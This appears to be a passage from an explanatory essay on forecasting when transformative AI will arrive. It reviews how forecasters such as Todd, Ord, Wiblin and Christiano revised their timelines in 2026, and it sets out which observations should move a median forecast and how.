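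A new method could matter more than any of this. 80,000 Hours counts a new source of progress every one or two years, and something as fundamental as the transformer about every ten years. This record is a reason to expect at least one more by 2030, though the next one may still need many more chips.

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, gives a 40% chance to transformative AI within a few years, 30% to a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. If "a few years" means by the end of 2029, linear interpolation between 40% at that date and 70% at the end of 2035 puts the median at about the end of 2031. He warns that his weights can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

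### Ord's case for a broad forecast

Ord thinks the evidence is too weak to choose between early and late dates. In his Forethought essay, he argues that anyone making a narrow forecast has to believe that equally well-informed people rarely see the question more clearly, although on average they do half the time. He suggests that it would be reasonable to mix three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. By March 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his dates later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

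This is good advice for someone who can't judge the arguments, but an equal mixture still counts some beliefs more than once. Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from computing power, so their estimates are not fully independent.

With a 10% weight, the worked example's median is late 2038, close to Ord's 2038, but its 80% interval ends in 2070, while his spans a century. The example assumes an exponential wait with a known mean, so it leaves out the possibility that the mean is badly wrong. A forecaster who isn't sure whether two ideas or ten are missing should combine distributions with several different means, which makes very late dates more likely but may hardly change the median.

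In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need further conceptual breakthroughs. The case for early AGI drops out at about that point, though Ord would wait a little longer before dropping it.

Commenters on Forethought's essay objected that his milestones are vague, since nobody can easily tell "permanently unemployable" from merely unemployed. He agreed, but knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose of estimating when work on AI needs to have had its effect. The vagueness matters little for forecasts this broad, because a few years' disagreement about when AI reached a milestone is small compared with the forecast interval.

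### How forecasts moved in 2026

Forecasts had been moving later when 2026 began. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how the first reasoning models made early dates popular and how opinion swung back in the second half of 2025. In January 2026, Wiblin would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027 and thought it would start to become plausible only by 2029 or 2030.

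By July he had moved all his forecasts about a year earlier. He could now imagine full automation in 2027 and thought it plausible in 2028 if trends continued. Useful agents had arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed, and AI revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected. Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its work, and its Mythos model was about three months ahead of schedule. In January he had attributed more than half of 2025's gains to letting models think for longer, and feared that AI was becoming uneconomical. He partly withdrew that argument because Redwood's cost analysis suggested otherwise.

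Messy work was his only reason to move his forecast later. The time horizon had doubled every four months, as he expected, so it didn't change his forecast. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture didn't change the forecast either, partly because OpenAI hadn't revealed how many attempts had failed.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, described a larger change in March, writing in a personal capacity. Wiblin quotes him as saying that the world was around the 90th percentile of his forecasts from 2019 and 2021, which presumably means that AI had advanced faster than in about 90% of the futures he had considered. He thought there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI arriving soon, and that its arrival in one to four years was consistent with trends.

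Christiano gave no median in that passage. He no longer had a lower limit, which should make early dates more probable, but "consistent with existing trends" is a weaker claim than "likely". Removing a lower limit may also move a median by only a few years, as adding one did for the forecaster whose median was the end of 2044.

Todd was similarly surprised on a smaller question. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

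Wiblin still sees a real chance that the process will last until the mid-2030s. He thinks four open questions explain most of the gap between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it in 15 to 25 years:

- How many skills does AI need before it can improve itself without people? Being a great programmer isn't enough, but it might not need the insight of the best researchers.
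- Do current models lack some crucial ability that is very hard to train, such as original insight or coping with situations far from their training data?
- How much does practice on work that a computer can check improve other work?
- Would automating AI research make much difference if chips are the bottleneck?

The two questions about missing abilities and practice largely determine how much weight to put on the early case. None of the questions had a clear answer by July, so it makes sense that he moved his dates by only about a year after six months of remarkable results.

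### What should move a median

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which observations would change a forecast. They would reconsider long timelines if AI completed multiweek software projects by itself, or substantially automated more than half of AI research. In Redwood Research's tests, AI had arguably met the first condition by March 2026, at least for software that is easy to check. Anyone who had accepted that condition should have revised their forecast then.

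| Observation | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-run shop competes successfully with human-run ones | Earlier | Current methods can handle messy work |
| AI improves faster on messy work than on clean work | Earlier | The gap may close without a new idea |
| Much larger models are no better at messy work | Later | A component is probably missing |
| A company automates its research but progress hardly speeds up | Later | Chips are the bottleneck |
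| AI revenue stops growing | Later | Companies can afford fewer chips |
| The time horizon keeps doubling every four months | Neither, if expected | The forecast already includes it |
| A year passes without human-level AI | Later | The early case loses weight |

The size of the change depends on how surprising the observation would be if the forecaster were wrong. Suppose a profitable AI-run shop is four times as likely if current methods suffice as if they don't. In the worked example, seeing one would raise the weight on the early case from 30% to 63% and move the median from late 2033 to early 2031. Conclusive evidence that a component is missing would move the median to late 2040. Evidence against the early case moves the median much further than evidence for it, because the late case includes very long waits.

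A year without human-level AI also counts as evidence, even if nothing else happens. In the example, the first such year delays the median by almost two years, to mid-2035. Forecasters who keep the same date until it passes ignore this evidence.

The opposite mistake is to count one event several times. A strong new model may raise METR's time horizon, a benchmark score and the Metaculus forecast in the same week, but all three increases come from one release. The AI Futures Project may have made a similar mistake when it lowered its task-length requirement because a new model had impressed its forecasters.

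Forecasts that answer different questions are also easy to confuse. Wiblin's one-year shift was in calendar dates. Six months had also passed, so the wait had shortened by a year and a half, and comparing waits would overstate the change. Todd's weights assume no major pause in AI development, but a forecast of when human-level AI will actually exist has to allow for one. If there is a 20% chance of a five-year pause, the forecaster should move 20% of the distribution five years later instead of adding one year to the median.
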